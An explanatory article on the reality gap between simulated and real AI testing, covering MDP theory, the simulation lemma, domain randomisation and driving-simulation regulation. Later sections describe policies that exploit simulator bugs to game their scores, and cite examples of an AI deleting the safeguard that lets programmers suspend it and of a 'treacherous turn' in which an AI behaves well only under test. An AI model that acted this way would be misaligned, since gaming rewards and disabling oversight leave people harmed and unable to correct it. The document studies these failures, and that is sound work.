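# From simulation to the real world: how AI tests mislead when the simulator leaves out actions and values

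## What a simulated test is and what it can leave out

A simulator is an artificial setting where an AI system acts and a program computes the responses from a model of the real setting. For a self-driving car, it is a virtual town with roads, traffic and weather. For a robot arm, it is a physics program that calculates how objects slide and collide. For a software agent (a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer), it is often a mock computer with invented files and colleagues. Developers train and test these systems in simulators before releasing them.

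No simulator matches reality in every respect. The difference between what happens in the simulator and in the corresponding real situation is called the reality gap. It comes partly from inaccuracies, such as virtual tyres that grip a little too well. It also comes from omissions, because a real car can do things for which the simulator has no command and can harm things that the simulator does not contain.

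### Why developers test in simulation

Simulation is useful largely because showing that a car is safe on real roads takes a great deal of driving. Suppose human drivers cause one death in every N kilometres. An equally dangerous car would still have about a 5% chance of driving 3N kilometres without a death, so a tester needs roughly 3N kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that the car is safer. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) put the requirement at hundreds of millions of kilometres and note that a change to the software can require fresh evidence. Road tests also expose other people to the failures that the tester is looking for.

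A simulator avoids most of these problems. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) describes rare and dangerous states in simulated data as "staged and replayed on demand". *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) stresses that two control programs can be tested on an identical scene, which never quite happens with physical robots. It also notes that one graphics processor can run thousands of simulated robots at once, faster than real time. In *The Waymo World Model* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in virtual ones, where its engineers can produce a tornado or an elephant in the road by typing a request.

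Regulators also accept simulation as part of the evidence. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and to show that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a tracker of vehicle rules, lists a proposal, also from June 2026, that would have manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

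### A car at a crossing

Saying where a simulator departs from reality requires a description of what a system faces when it acts, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of the reality gap on the MDP's four main parts. An MDP could describe, for example, a car 20 metres from a pedestrian crossing, with a woman standing at the kerb.

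- States are the situations that can occur: the car's position and speed, where the woman is, whether she has started to walk.
- Actions are what the car can do. Here it can hold its speed or brake.
- Transitions are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after a given action. If the car holds its speed, say, the woman waits with probability 0.99 and steps out into its path with probability 0.01.
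- Rewards are the scores that attach to what happens. Let passing without delay earn 10, stopping for her earn 6, and hitting her cost 1,000.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the actions it tries, with the aim of finding a policy π that has the highest expected total reward, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The crossing has only one step, so γ has no effect. Holding speed has an expected reward of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, and braking has an expected reward of 6, so the best policy is to brake.

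A real car must estimate the state from camera images and other sensor readings. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore use a partially observable MDP, which adds a model of the sensor readings the car receives in each state. This matters at the crossing because the woman's intentions are part of the state, but no camera records them.

### Four kinds of difference

Wrong transitions are the most familiar kind of error. If the simulated woman steps out once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100, holding speed is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99. That is more than braking is worth, so training in this simulator produces a car that does not slow down. Braking becomes the better choice only when the probability of her stepping out is above about 0.4%. On the road, the policy of holding speed is worth −0.1. Aljalbout and colleagues call such a difference in a policy's results the performance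 gap, and they call the difference between the two environments the reality gap. A policy that always brakes scores 6 both in the simulator and on the road, so its performance gap is zero even though the simulator is just as wrong as before. An imperfect simulator can therefore be good enough for a policy whose results do not depend on what the simulator gets wrong.

Training tends to find policies that exploit a simulator's errors, because reward gained through an error counts the same as any other reward. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation this way. They note, among many other inaccuracies, that simulators treat flexible parts as rigid, rarely model how a battery's voltage sags under load, and usually replace people with simplified figures that move in set patterns. Some faults are wrong numbers, such as a friction coefficient, which measurement can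 correct. Others are missing mechanisms, and *Physical AI* points out that no choice of parameters repairs a model that omits the twisting of a cable.

The second kind of omission is a missing state or feature. At the real crossing, a child may be standing behind a parked van or the road may be icy, but the simulator has no parked vans and no variable for ice. The simulator can also leave out the limits of real sensors. Da and colleagues observe that simulators often give the policy a complete and clean description of the situation, whereas real sensors miss things and add noise. If a policy always receives the pedestrian's exact position in training, nothing teaches it to be cautious about pedestrians it cannot see.

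A missing action is something that the system can do in reality but cannot do, or does not know it can do, in the simulator. The simulated car can only hold its speed or brake, while the real one could also steer round the woman through the cycle lane. Simulators restrict actions for good reasons of cost and simplicity, but the restrictions are sometimes severe. In *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning*, Francis, Kitamura and colleagues (2021) describe simulated navigation tasks in which the only actions are to turn left, turn right, move forward or stop. A robot limited to these actions cannot push a chair aside, so a thousand runs without a damaged chair don't show how it would treat chairs if it could push them. Da and colleagues also include an action gap among their causes, but they mean the milder problem that simulated actions are coarser than real ones and take effect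 without delay. Standard MDPs also assume that the decision-maker knows every available action, an assumption that *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) drops.

Missing values are things people care about that the simulator cannot affect or does not count in its score. Suppose a car drives through a deep puddle by the kerb and soaks the woman. In a simulator without water, nothing happens to her. Another simulator may compute the splash correctly, but the score does not count it because nobody thought to include a penalty. In both cases the system trains on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what its designers want. Da and colleagues attribute part of the problem to designers writing the reward with the simulator in front of them, which leaves out cases that never come up there. *Physical AI* describes an industrial test that credits a robot for pushing a part to the right depth even though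 the part would not hold in a real fixture.

These kinds overlap, and omissions in particular tend to occur together. If a simulator has no cycle lane, the car cannot enter one, and there are no cyclists there to injure. Adding only the lane would supply the missing action but not the missing value, which is the cyclists' safety, so a car trained in the improved simulator might learn to use the lane freely.

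### False confidence and false alarm

A gap between simulator and reality matters to a tester when it changes the result of a test. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of the subject, call the two ways this can happen false confidence and false alarm. False confidence occurs when a system passes a test in simulation that it would fail in reality, as with the car that learned to hold its speed among unusually patient pedestrians. A false alarm occurs when a system fails a test in simulation that it would pass in reality. For example, if the virtual road is too slippery, the car may slide over the crossing, and engineers may spend a week on a fault that exists only in the simulator.

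False confidence is worse than a false alarm, because it puts a dangerous car on the road, while a false alarm wastes effort. Which error a test produces depends partly on how the simulator differs from the world. Wrong transitions can produce either error, depending on whether the simulator makes driving safer or more dangerous than it really is. A missing action can also produce either, because the simulator might leave out a harmful shortcut or a swerve that would have avoided a collision. A missing value mostly produces false confidence, because a car can pass the test despite causing damage that the test doesn't measure.

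### Replaying a recording and closing the loop

Many tests called simulations do not let the system's actions affect what happens next. In a replay, or open-loop, test, the tester feeds the system a recording of a real drive and compares the action it chooses at each moment with what the human driver did. The recording continues unchanged whatever the system chooses. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it observes next. For example, if the car brakes late, the next image shows the pedestrian closer.

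*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second stretches against recorded traffic, with Bench2Drive, which runs routes of several minutes among simulated cars that react. A car that cuts in sharply can look safe in NAVSIM because the car behind keeps to its recorded path, whereas in Bench2Drive the car behind may brake or swerve, and the cars may crash.

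Small errors can also add up faster in a closed-loop test than in a replay. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a replay scores a policy in situations the expert driver reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations its own choices lead to. If a policy that copies the expert departs from the expert's choice once in 1,000 steps, a replay finds an average of 0.1 mistakes on a 100-step trip. In a closed-loop test, one mistake can put the car in a position its training never covered, where at worst every remaining step goes wrong too. With an error rate of ε and a trip of T steps, the expected number of bad steps can then reach about εT²/2, which is 5 in this example. Doubling the trip's length doubles the replay figure to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the closed-loop figure, to 20. *Physical AI* gives the general result, published by Stéphane Ross and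 Drew Bagnell in 2010, that the performance lost by copying the expert can grow with the square of the trip's length. A car that recovers well from its mistakes stays far below this worst case.

Closing the loop adds the reactions that a replayed recording leaves out, but those reactions may be unrealistic. The other cars in a recording behave like real drivers because real drivers were at the wheel. Once they have to react to the tested car, a program must work out what they do. *DriveE2E* (2025) takes a middle course by letting the tested car move freely while other road users follow their recorded paths, so nobody gets out of its way. Waymo uses a learned simulator to rerun recorded drives along a different route, for instance to find out whether its car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The simulator generates what the car would have seen on that route and everything that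 follows from the change.

### Two kinds of system and one question

Systems differ in how they can respond to situations that the simulator left out. A narrow parametric system, as the term is used here, has a fixed form and a set list of inputs, and it applies the same formula to new cases. For example, an emergency brake that computes stopping distance from speed and gap computes the same distance on ice as on dry tarmac. A large neural network also has parameters, but it need not be narrow in this sense. A flexible system can form new features and find new actions, in further training or in use. A software agent that lacks a tool for its task and writes one is flexible, and it may do things its designers did not list.

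Many systems lie in between. *Physical AI* describes robot policies that infer a heavier load from their recent movements, without being given that information, and adjust. They adjust only by varying movements they already have.

People disagree about what a system's good behaviour in a simulator shows about how it will behave outside. One view holds that the reality gap is an ordinary engineering error, which developers can measure and reduce until good behaviour in the simulator is sound evidence of good behaviour in the real world. A second view holds that missing actions and missing values are a different kind of problem, since a flexible system may behave well in simulation only because the simulator lacks the options and victims that the system will find outside. A third view, which Jacob Cannell set out in 2022 in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, is that simulated worlds are the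 place to test and improve designs for AI systems safely over many rounds. On this view, the tests evaluate the design, not the finished agent that will later act in the world.

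## The view that the gap is an error to be measured and reduced

On the view that the reality gap is an ordinary engineering error, a simulator is a measuring instrument. A thermometer that reads two degrees high is still useful to anyone who knows about the error. A simulator whose stopping distances are within half a metre of the real ones is likewise good enough to test a car that, in simulation, stops two metres short of the crossing. The engineer compares the simulator with reality on a sample of cases, estimates its typical error, and requires a margin larger than that error. If the margin is too thin, the engineer can use a better simulator or test the car on a track.

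In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) warns that simulators learned from data are always approximate and can be badly wrong about situations unlike that data. He takes some mismatch to be inevitable and looks for training methods that cope with it. So an engineer who wants others to rely on a simulator has to state both how large its error is and in which situations that error was measured.

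### The simulation lemma

The main mathematical support for this view is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) for a learner that builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores. The lemma limits the error in the model's estimate of a policy's total reward when the model's error at each step is small. Kearns and Singh capped the error in each transition probability separately, but the version below follows Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) and caps the total error in each state.

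Take one policy and run it in two MDPs, the real one and the simulator, which have the same states, the same actions and the same discount factor γ. Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, so no policy can be worth more than Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ), which is what it would earn by collecting Rmax at every step for ever. Write R(s) for the expected real reward in state s, P(s′|s) for the real probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, and V(s) for the real value of starting in s. R_sim, P_sim and V_sim are the same quantities in the simulator. Two numbers describe the simulator's error:

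- e_R is the largest difference between R(s) and R_sim(s) in any state.
- e_P is the largest total absolute difference between the transition probabilities, Σ|P(s′|s) − P_sim(s′|s)|, in any state.

If the woman at the kerb steps out with probability 0.01 in reality and 0.005 in the simulator, the probability that she waits is also off by 0.005, so the total difference is 0.01.

The proof takes four steps.

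1. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next: V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′). The same equation holds inside the simulator.
2. Subtract the simulator's equation from the real one, then add and subtract γ Σ P_sim(s′|s) V(s′). The result is V(s) − V_sim(s) = [R(s) − R_sim(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P_sim(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P_sim(s′|s) [V(s′) − V_sim(s′)].
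3. Limit each part. The reward part is at most e_R. The last part is γ times an average of value differences, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest value difference in any state. For the middle part, note that both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the constant Vmax/2 from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. The values then lie between −Vmax/2 and Vmax/2, and the middle part is at most γ·e_P·Vmax/2.
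4. These limits hold in every state, including the one where the difference equals D. Hence D ≤ e_R + γ·e_P·Vmax/2 + γD, and collecting the D terms gives D ≤ [e_R + γ·e_P·Vmax/2]/(1 − γ).

The car at the crossing is an example of the middle part, without discounting because there is only one step. The simulated woman stepped out once in 1,000 times and the real one once in 100. The probabilities of stepping out and of not stepping out each differ by 0.009, a total difference of 0.018. Rewards ran from −1,000 to 10, a range of 1,010. Half the product of 0.018 and 1,010 is 9.09, which is exactly the difference between the average reward for holding speed in the simulator, 8.99, and on the road, −0.1.

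### Long tasks

Let e_R = 0, e_P = 0.01 and Rmax = 1. At γ = 0.9, Vmax is 10 and the bound is 0.9 × 0.01 × 5/0.1 = 0.45. A tester who measures a value of 8 in the simulator then knows that the real value lies between 7.55 and 8.45. At γ = 0.99, Vmax is 100 and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 × 50/0.01 = 49.5, so if the measured value is 80, the real value could be anywhere from 30.5 to the maximum of 100. At γ = 0.999, Vmax is 1,000 and the bound is 4,995, so it doesn't rule out any possible value.

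The reason is the length of the task. Kearns and Singh show that a policy collects nearly all of its discounted reward within a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or a small multiple of that. Over a longer horizon, errors can occur at more steps, and each error can affect more future reward. The bound therefore grows with the square of the horizon, while the scale grows only linearly. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 6,000 steps in a ten-minute drive. At that horizon, keeping the bound within 5% of Vmax would require e_P to be below about 0.000017, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure pedestrian behavior that precisely.

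Some of this comes from loose algebra in the usual proof, which, Lobel and Parr point out, adds more misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the real and simulated state distributions, which is at least (1 − e_P/2)^t after t steps. For Rmax = 1, their bound is 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R)/(1 − γ(1 − e_P/2)). With the same e_P of 0.01, the bound is 0.43 out of 10, 33.1 out of 100 and 833 out of 1,000.

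Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of MDPs that reaches the bound, so it can't be tightened further without extra assumptions. In one MDP the system stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the other it has a probability of e_P/2 at each step of moving to a state that earns nothing and has no exit. A fatal crash has much the same structure, so the worst case is a realistic one for a car.

Engineers can still reply that a worst case is a poor guide to typical errors. Jamieson's slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning give an exact formula in place of the lemma's inequality. When only the transitions are wrong, the difference in value is γ(I − γP_sim)⁻¹(P − P_sim)V. This adds up the simulator's errors in the value of what comes next, over the situations the policy visits in the simulator, with less weight on later ones. An error therefore counts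 only if it occurs where the policy goes and confuses outcomes of different value. A simulator that mixes up red and blue parked cars may have a very large e_P and still give the right value for the policy. It therefore makes sense to measure brakes and pedestrians closely and ignore the colour of parked cars.

### Choosing a policy, and what the lemma assumes

Developers also use simulators to choose a policy, which can double the loss. Suppose A is the best policy in reality and B is the best in the simulator. B's shortfall in reality is the sum of three differences: A's real value minus its simulated value, A's simulated value minus B's, and B's simulated value minus its real value. The second difference cannot be positive, since B is the simulator's best policy. The other two are each at most the bound. The shortfall is therefore at most twice the bound, as Lobel and Parr observe. In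 the example with γ = 0.99, that is 66 out of 100, even with their tighter figure.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three-part argument and also divides the error at each step into two components. Response error occurs when the simulator computes the wrong result for the state the system is in. State-displacement error occurs when the simulated system has drifted into different states from the real one. Comparing single steps with reality reveals response error, but state-displacement error shows up only in longer runs.

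All of this assumes that the simulator and the world have the same states, actions and measure of value. Kearns and Singh define a good approximation only for MDPs "over the same state space". If the real car can steer through a cycle lane and the simulator has no such command, there are no simulated probabilities to subtract from the real ones, so e_P is undefined. If the score leaves out the harm to the soaked pedestrian, e_R is as large as that harm, but nobody can include it in an estimate of e_R without first thinking of it.

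Kearns and Singh's own algorithm counts a state as known only after trying every action there many times. It merges all the other states into a single one that gives no reward and has no exit, and it applies the lemma only to the known part. The model therefore contains no guesses about the unknown states. A tester could similarly record "no result" whenever a simulated car enters conditions that nobody has compared with reality.

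### The best simulated policy can fail

Even when the simulator and the real world share the same states, actions and rewards, the policy that scores highest in simulation can be worthless in the real world. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) study this case for robot hands in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. They call a state-action pair "realizable" if some policy has a positive probability of reaching that state and taking that action in the real world. A policy trained in simulation is realizable if every state-action pair it visits in simulation is realizable.

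They illustrate the problem with a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb. In reality a barrier blocks the direct route, but the simulator leaves it out. They also sketch a proof with a five-state model, in which the shortest simulated route to the goal passes through a state from which the real system cannot recover. The policy that performs best in the simulator takes that route and gets stuck, while a policy trained on real experience reaches the goal.

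Suppose the five states in the barrier example are the start, the space where the barrier stands, two points on a detour, and the goal, which gives a reward of 1 on arrival. The direct route takes two steps and the detour takes three. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 in the simulator and the detour 0.81, so training selects the direct route. On the real robot, the barrier holds the arm at the start, so the direct route is worth 0, while the detour is still worth 0.81.

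The simulator in this example is right about every move except those through the barrier, so its average error over all moves could be small. But e_P is the largest error in any state, and it reaches its maximum value of 2 at the start, where the arm moves on with probability 1 in the simulator and stays put with probability 1 in reality. Training then favors the direct route through the barrier, because the simulator's error makes that route look good.

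### Fitting the simulator, adding noise and varying it at random

The most direct way to reduce the gap is to fit the simulator to measurements. Engineers perform the same manoeuvre in reality and in simulation, then adjust the simulator's parameters until the results agree. Suppose a simulated car with a friction coefficient of 0.7 stops from 50 km/h in 14 metres, while the real car takes 16. Lowering the coefficient to about 0.61 makes the simulated car stop in 16 metres too.

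But agreement in one test can hide a wrong cause. If the extra two metres really come from a delay of 0.14 seconds in the brakes, the fitted simulator will be right only at 50 km/h. From 100 km/h it predicts a stop about four metres too long, which is harmless. From 20 km/h it predicts a stop about half a metre too short, which matters in a car park. Measuring at several speeds exposes the fault. In *Sim-to-Real: Learning Agile Locomotion for Quadruped Robots* (2018), Jie Tan and colleagues added a more accurate motor model and realistic delays to their simulator, then used it to teach a four-legged robot to trot and gallop. Yu and colleagues now build their simulated scenes by scanning the real objects with a phone app.

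Another method is to add noise to the simulator. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles or approach a light. They compared simulators with no noise, with about as much noise as the real sensors and motors had, and with twice as much. The controllers transferred best to the real robot when the simulated noise was close to the real level. Without noise, controllers could evolve to depend on impossibly exact readings, and with too much, they could evolve to rely on the noise itself.

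Jakobi took the idea further in 1997 with what he called minimal simulations. The designer first lists the few features of the world that the desired behaviour needs, and models those reasonably well. Everything else in the simulator changes at random from one trial to the next, so that controllers don't evolve to rely on it. Jakobi used a very crude simulator to evolve a controller for a robot that passed a light in a corridor and then turned at a junction towards the side the light had been on. The method depends on the designer's list, because the controller evolves to treat anything missing from it as noise.

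Domain randomisation applies much the same principle to modern machine learning. The developer trains the system in many randomly varied versions of a simulator, hoping that the real world will resemble another version. If θ stands for the settings of one version and J_θ(π) for the total reward of policy π in it, the developer looks for the policy with the highest average J_θ(π) over all the versions. In an early demonstration in 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random and often absurd textures. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

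The crossing shows when randomisation works. The real woman steps out with probability 1%, and braking is the better choice whenever that probability is above about 0.4%. If the developer, who doesn't know the true figure, draws it evenly from between 0.1% and 1%, the average is 0.55%, holding speed is worth 4.4 on average against 6 for braking, and the car learns to brake. If the developer draws from between 0.05% and 0.5%, the average is 0.275%, holding speed is worth 7.2, and the car learns to drive on. Randomisation replaces an unknown number with a range, which somebody still has to choose well. When the range is wide, a policy that can't identify which version of the simulator it is in, and adapt, has to settle for behaviour that works tolerably in all of them.

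Yu and colleagues vary the size, mass, friction and starting position of objects, and push objects during trials so that the robot learns to recover. Their simulated task ends up harder than the real one. The policy they start from succeeds in 1.8% of simulated trials and 37.8% of real ones. As a test, the simulator would greatly underestimate the policy's real success rate, but the extra difficulty is an advantage for training.

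### Optimisation that finds the errors

The main objection to the instrument view is that training favours policies that exploit a simulator's errors, whereas a thermometer's errors do not affect which temperatures it is used to measure. Suppose every policy is worth 5 in reality, and the simulator scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The highest score among ten policies will average about 5.15, and among a thousand about 5.32, even though the policies are all equally good. Accuracy measured on ordinary behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on the behaviour that training selects.

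*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many colleagues, collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve designs inside computers. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual swimming creatures. His program computed motion in small time steps, and fast movements made its rounding errors accumulate. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors propelled them through the water at impossible speeds. Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake landing aircraft and penalized large forces. Some programs applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score.

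One famous case in the collection has a different cause. When Sims rewarded creatures on land for speed, some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because falling is fast. The score was a poor measure of what Sims wanted, and a more accurate simulator would not have helped, because a real tower would fall too.

Engineers have several answers. Exploits are bugs, and a training run that finds one is useful because developers can repair it and train again. Randomly varying the simulation makes many exploits unreliable, because a trick that needs one exact friction coefficient fails in most versions. Developers can also restrict training to behaviour that already works in reality, as Yu and colleagues do. They first train a policy to imitate human demonstrations on the real robot and then freeze it. In any situation, this policy can produce a range of actions, depending on a random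 input. Training in simulation adjusts only that input, so it can favour the faster or more precise of these actions but cannot add new ones. Their best version also allows small corrections to the policy's actions.

They tested the idea on eight tasks for a robot hand, such as screwing in a light bulb and picking up a credit card. The average success rates were:

| Policy | In simulation | On the real robot |
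|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human demonstrations only | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unrestricted training in simulation | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Training with a penalty for departing from demonstrated behaviour | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the imitated actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Choice among the imitated actions | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Choice among the imitated actions, with small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

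Unrestricted training raised the simulated success rate more than thirtyfold but halved the real one. In one task, the robot learned to strike the table hard and exploit a quirk of simulated contact to trap a ball. In another, it twisted the light bulb so forcefully that the real stand came off the table. The drop in real success is large, but smaller differences between rows may be chance because each task had only 8 to 24 real trials.

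The five policies trained in the simulator ranked in the same order there as on the real robot. This supports the weaker claim, which Yu and colleagues assume for realizable policies, that a simulator with large errors can still be used to compare policies. But the untrained starting policy came last in simulation and beat two of the trained policies on the real robot. A developer who trusted the simulator would have correctly identified the best kind of training but wrongly concluded that unrestricted training was better than none.

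These replies also have limits. People can repair an exploit only if they notice it. A creature that swims at impossible speed is easy to spot, but in a bottle-grasping task the unrestricted policy merely turned the hand's middle finger inwards, which made the grip less stable. The policy succeeded in 84% of simulated trials and 50% of real ones. Random variation protects only against differences in the features it varies, so it doesn't help with a barrier that every version of the simulator leaves out.

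Restricting the actions worked best in these experiments, and it works by preventing the policy from finding new ones. When Yu and colleagues adapted a bottle-grasping policy to pick up a carrot, its success rate rose from 22% to 67%, because the policy sometimes pinched bottles by the neck and could use the same pinch on the carrot. A cup-grasping policy contained no pinch, and training could not add one. That loss may be acceptable for a robot hand, but a developer who wants a flexible system wants it to come up with actions that nobody demonstrated, and so can't use this protection in the same form.

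### What regulators ask for

Approval authorities apply the instrument view when a manufacturer offers simulated tests as evidence. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment of the simulation tools. It covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the purpose. The manufacturer has to check that the software computes what it should, find the parameters that affect the results most, and compare the output with physical tests. An amending act has since revised some definitions and replaced the paragraph that makes approval subject to the technical specifications.

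The first global rules for self-driving cars followed on 24 June 2026. According to the AFP report *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* in The Korea Herald, parties to a 1958 agreement voted unanimously for a regulation that allows a vehicle approved in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China, which are outside that agreement, were among 13 countries that added the same rules to a 1998 agreement, under which members don't have to recognize each other's approvals. The 1958 version is numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

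Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to be in force within about a month, while the secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the version under the 1958 agreement, which gives its members six months to object. If that date is right, Regulation 185 is not yet in force in October 2026.

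Under the new rules, the manufacturer must combine the results of its simulated, track and road tests in a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle can handle the whole driving task. It must also keep monitoring the vehicles after release, which in time provides real measurements to compare with the simulated ones. Authorities can run simulated tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. According to a European Commission note of April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests are expected to stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools, which is consistent with the proposal that manufacturers document those limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers a document that is meant to explain the requirements, including those on credibility, with examples.

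Under the instrument view, somebody must also decide how much error is acceptable, and for vehicle rules in general this is still undecided. In May 2026 up to 55 participants, including industry associations, met to discuss extending virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. Most wanted to start from the text on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists the treatment of uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the points they still had to agree on.

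## The view that missing actions and values are not ordinary error

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to direct warehouse robots and scores it by the number of parcels they move per hour. In the simulator, the robots can travel only along the aisles, which allows 10 parcels an hour. The real warehouse also has a staff walkway. Robots that cut through it move 14 parcels an hour, but each hour there is a 2% chance that one of them injures somebody, which the company would count as a loss of 1,000.

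| Route | In the simulator? | Score per hour | Expected injury cost per hour | True value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisles | Yes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Staff walkway | No | 14 | 20 | −6 |

An agent that maximises its score will take the walkway as soon as it finds it. The company would then do better to switch the agent off, which is worth 0.

Suppose one agent maximises parcels and another maximises parcels minus a penalty for injuries, which is what the company really wants. In the simulator, both send the robots down the aisles and score 10 on every shift, so no test there can tell them apart. An engineer who initially thought the company was equally likely to have either agent should still think so after a thousand simulated shifts.

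The simulator can be right about everything it contains and still lack the walkway. If engineers repeat some of its runs in reality, every one of those runs uses the aisles, so the results could match perfectly. This comparison would reveal a wrong friction coefficient but not a missing walkway, which is the main reason for treating omissions as something other than ordinary error.

A partial repair can make matters worse, as with the cycle lane at the crossing. If engineers add the walkway to the simulator but no staff, both agents use it, nobody gets hurt, and the test shows a 40% improvement. If they also add the staff, the agents behave differently and the test works, provided someone checks the routes. Someone who only counted injuries would need about 149 simulated hours for a 95% chance of seeing one. The full repair is easy once somebody has thought of the walkway and the people on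 it, so the dispute is about the options and victims that nobody has thought of.

### More options, more problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), put the argument in general form. Arbital's *Context disaster*, his article for a website of technical explanations, considers an AI whose behaviour is coherent enough to describe as maximising some utility function U. Human values are V, on a scale where 0 is the result of never running the AI. At an early time t the AI can choose from a narrow set of policies, Π₁. At a later time u, because it has become more intelligent or gained new material means, it can choose from a wider set, Π₂. Let π₁ be the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U that the AI has found, and π₂ the corresponding policy in Π₂. "More options, more problems" is then the case where three things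 hold:

- E[V | π₁] > 0 by the programmers' estimate at time t. They expect the AI's early policy to be good for people.
- E[V | π₁] > 0 by the AI's own estimate at time t. The AI predicts the same.
- E[V | π₂] < 0 by the AI's estimate at time u. The policy that now maximises U is bad for people.

In the warehouse, U is the number of parcels, Π₁ contains only the aisle route, and Π₂ also contains the walkway. V is 10 for the agent's choice from Π₁ and −6 for its choice from Π₂. U is the same in both cases, so V can change sign without any fault or drift inside the agent. The "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only while people are testing it, is a separate case. There, the second estimate is already negative because the AI expects its policy to end badly for people.

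Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Later it could also give them heroin, stretch their mouths with steel fingers or fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The example is deliberately crude, but it is realistic in one part, where the AI discovers that tickling works and the programmers patch its goal to exclude tickling. The patch rules out one way of producing smiles and leaves the rest of the goal unchanged, so when the AI has more options, they are likely to include another method close to the excluded one.

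In another of his examples, programmers install a safeguard that detects a certain kind of bad reasoning, suspends the AI and lets them edit its goals. The safeguard works in every test. A more advanced version of the AI can edit its own program, and it deletes the safeguard because running that code can only lower the AI's expected U. The missing action is the AI's edit to its own program, and the tests were sound as long as the AI couldn't make that edit.

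Early tests still have some value. Arbital compares them to drawing balls from a barrel. Draws from barrel A give statistical guarantees about further draws from A but not about draws from barrel B, though they can still be informative about B if the barrels are alike. Yudkowsky claims there are specific reasons to expect the barrels to differ, so nobody should be very surprised when good early behaviour fails to last.

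### When a reward leaves something out

Having more policies to choose from does not by itself turn a good outcome into a bad one. Among the thousand equally good policies that a simulator scored with random errors, the top scorer was as good as the rest. A high score does harm only if achieving it worsens something the score leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when this must happen.

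In their model, the world has L attributes that people value, and utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint limits how high the attributes can be together. A robot receives a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and it maximizes that reward within the constraint.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can total at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, because those are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and that none of the four can fall below 0.

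| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting point. Evaluators who stopped midway would find that the system had made everyone better off.

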